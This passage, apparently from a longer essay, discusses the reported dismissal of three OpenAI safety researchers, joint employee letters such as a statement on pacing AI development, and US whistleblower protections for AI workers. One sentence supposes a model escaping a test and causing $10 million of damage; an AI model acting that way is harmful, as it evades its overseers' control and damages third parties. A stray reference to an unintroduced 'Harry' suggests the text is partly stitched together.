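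OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, were set to delete messages automatically. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert. It also notes that police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives met, so the company had other reasons to worry about its secrets.

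The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They explained their side on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. The table sets their explanations beside the reasons each of them reports or suspects.

| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, according to the researcher | The researcher's explanation |
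|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, given verbally and not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Wang | She had access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, she asked IT to remove it, and she reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |
| Balesni | He believes that he put safety before the company's short-term interests | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

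Both sides could be partly right. The letter shows that Balesni shared some material with outsiders, so one question is whether he removed enough. Someone can break a rule about information in good faith, especially if the rule is changing, and a company can punish a real breach more harshly because it dislikes the employee's views. The deleted messages might have settled some of this. Many people use the deletion setting for ordinary privacy, but it also leaves the researchers without messages they could use to clear themselves. OpenAI could explain its case without revealing its model designs, and until it does, outsiders have no good way to judge whether the dismissals were fair.

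Korbak defends himself as a professional would, by saying that he did the job his employer gave him. Harry wouldn't have accepted that excuse. In their letter, the three asked for more rules, including a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also wrote that OpenAI's mission had been central to their lives, so the same person can have a strong sense of mission and want proper procedures.

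Whatever the true reason, the dismissals may frighten other staff. Korbak and colleagues argue that if conduct that was normal one month can get you fired the next, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Cautious employees will then avoid some conversations that OpenAI would have permitted. METR and other outside evaluators need those conversations to do their work.

Raising a concern inside the company hadn't always worked either. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman, asking him to promise not to fire people who share safety information. Constantin reports that the Democrats, citing the *New York Times*, said two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

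### Speaking out together

A large group is harder to punish than one person. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and 394 of them worked at OpenAI, according to the dismissed researchers. Wang had coined the term "pacing".

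Signing the statement was easier than criticising an employer would have been, because it doesn't accuse any company and senior executives signed it too. Even so, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from 28 July, shows 267 anonymous signatories out of 1,134, nearly a quarter. Some may simply dislike publicity, but others were probably unsure how their managers would react.

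Employees also learn from joint letters how many colleagues agree with them. Suppose 300 people at a company would each object to a decision if they knew 100 others would too. If they never find out about each other, nobody objects. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI made a similar point in a letter asking for limits on military AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they thought the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a tactic that works only if nobody knows where the others stand.

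### What protects someone who objects

A confidentiality agreement can stop employees from describing what they know. They can sometimes negotiate its terms, as Joe Carlsmith did before joining Anthropic, but few newcomers have the reputation to do this. American employees have only patchy legal protection. The table lists the main protections and proposals that Sayidali and colleagues described in August 2026.

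| Law or proposal | Whom it covers | What danger they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal government employees | A "substantial and specific" danger to the public |
| SB 53, a California law | AI company employees | A risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion of damage |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI company employees | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security |
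| Amendment to the annual defence bill (proposed) | AI company employees and contractors | Nearly the same as the proposal above |

Suppose an engineer thinks that a model could escape from a test and do $10 million of damage to another company, without hurting anyone. California's law wouldn't protect a warning about this, because its threshold for damage is $1 billion. Either federal proposal might protect it, if the engineer had reasonable grounds for the belief. Both would also prevent companies from making employees agree in advance to settle such disputes in private arbitration, so the public would be more likely to hear about them.

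A better law might not have saved the three researchers' jobs. It would more clearly protect someone who reports a danger to the government than someone who discusses unpublished research with a friend at a nonprofit. An employee also has to show that they were fired because of the warning, and the company will usually give another reason. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her firing was unrelated to her objections.

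For many people, another job is better protection than a lawsuit. Kokotajlo went on to lead a forecasting group, and Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR. In 2009 someone who fell out with the Singularity Institute had almost nowhere else to work on the problem for a living, and a few donors decided whether the Institute survived. Its staff could criticise any AI company, since none of those companies paid them, but they weren't free to say everything. People at MIRI discouraged Jessica Taylor from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, and her account of working there came out years after she left.

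A researcher who leaves a company today usually gives up far more money than Taylor would have by leaving MIRI, but has a much better chance of staying in the field. That chance depends on nonprofits, many of which rely on funding from Coefficient Giving. The chance is smallest for someone who thinks both the AI companies and the largest funder are making a terrible mistake.
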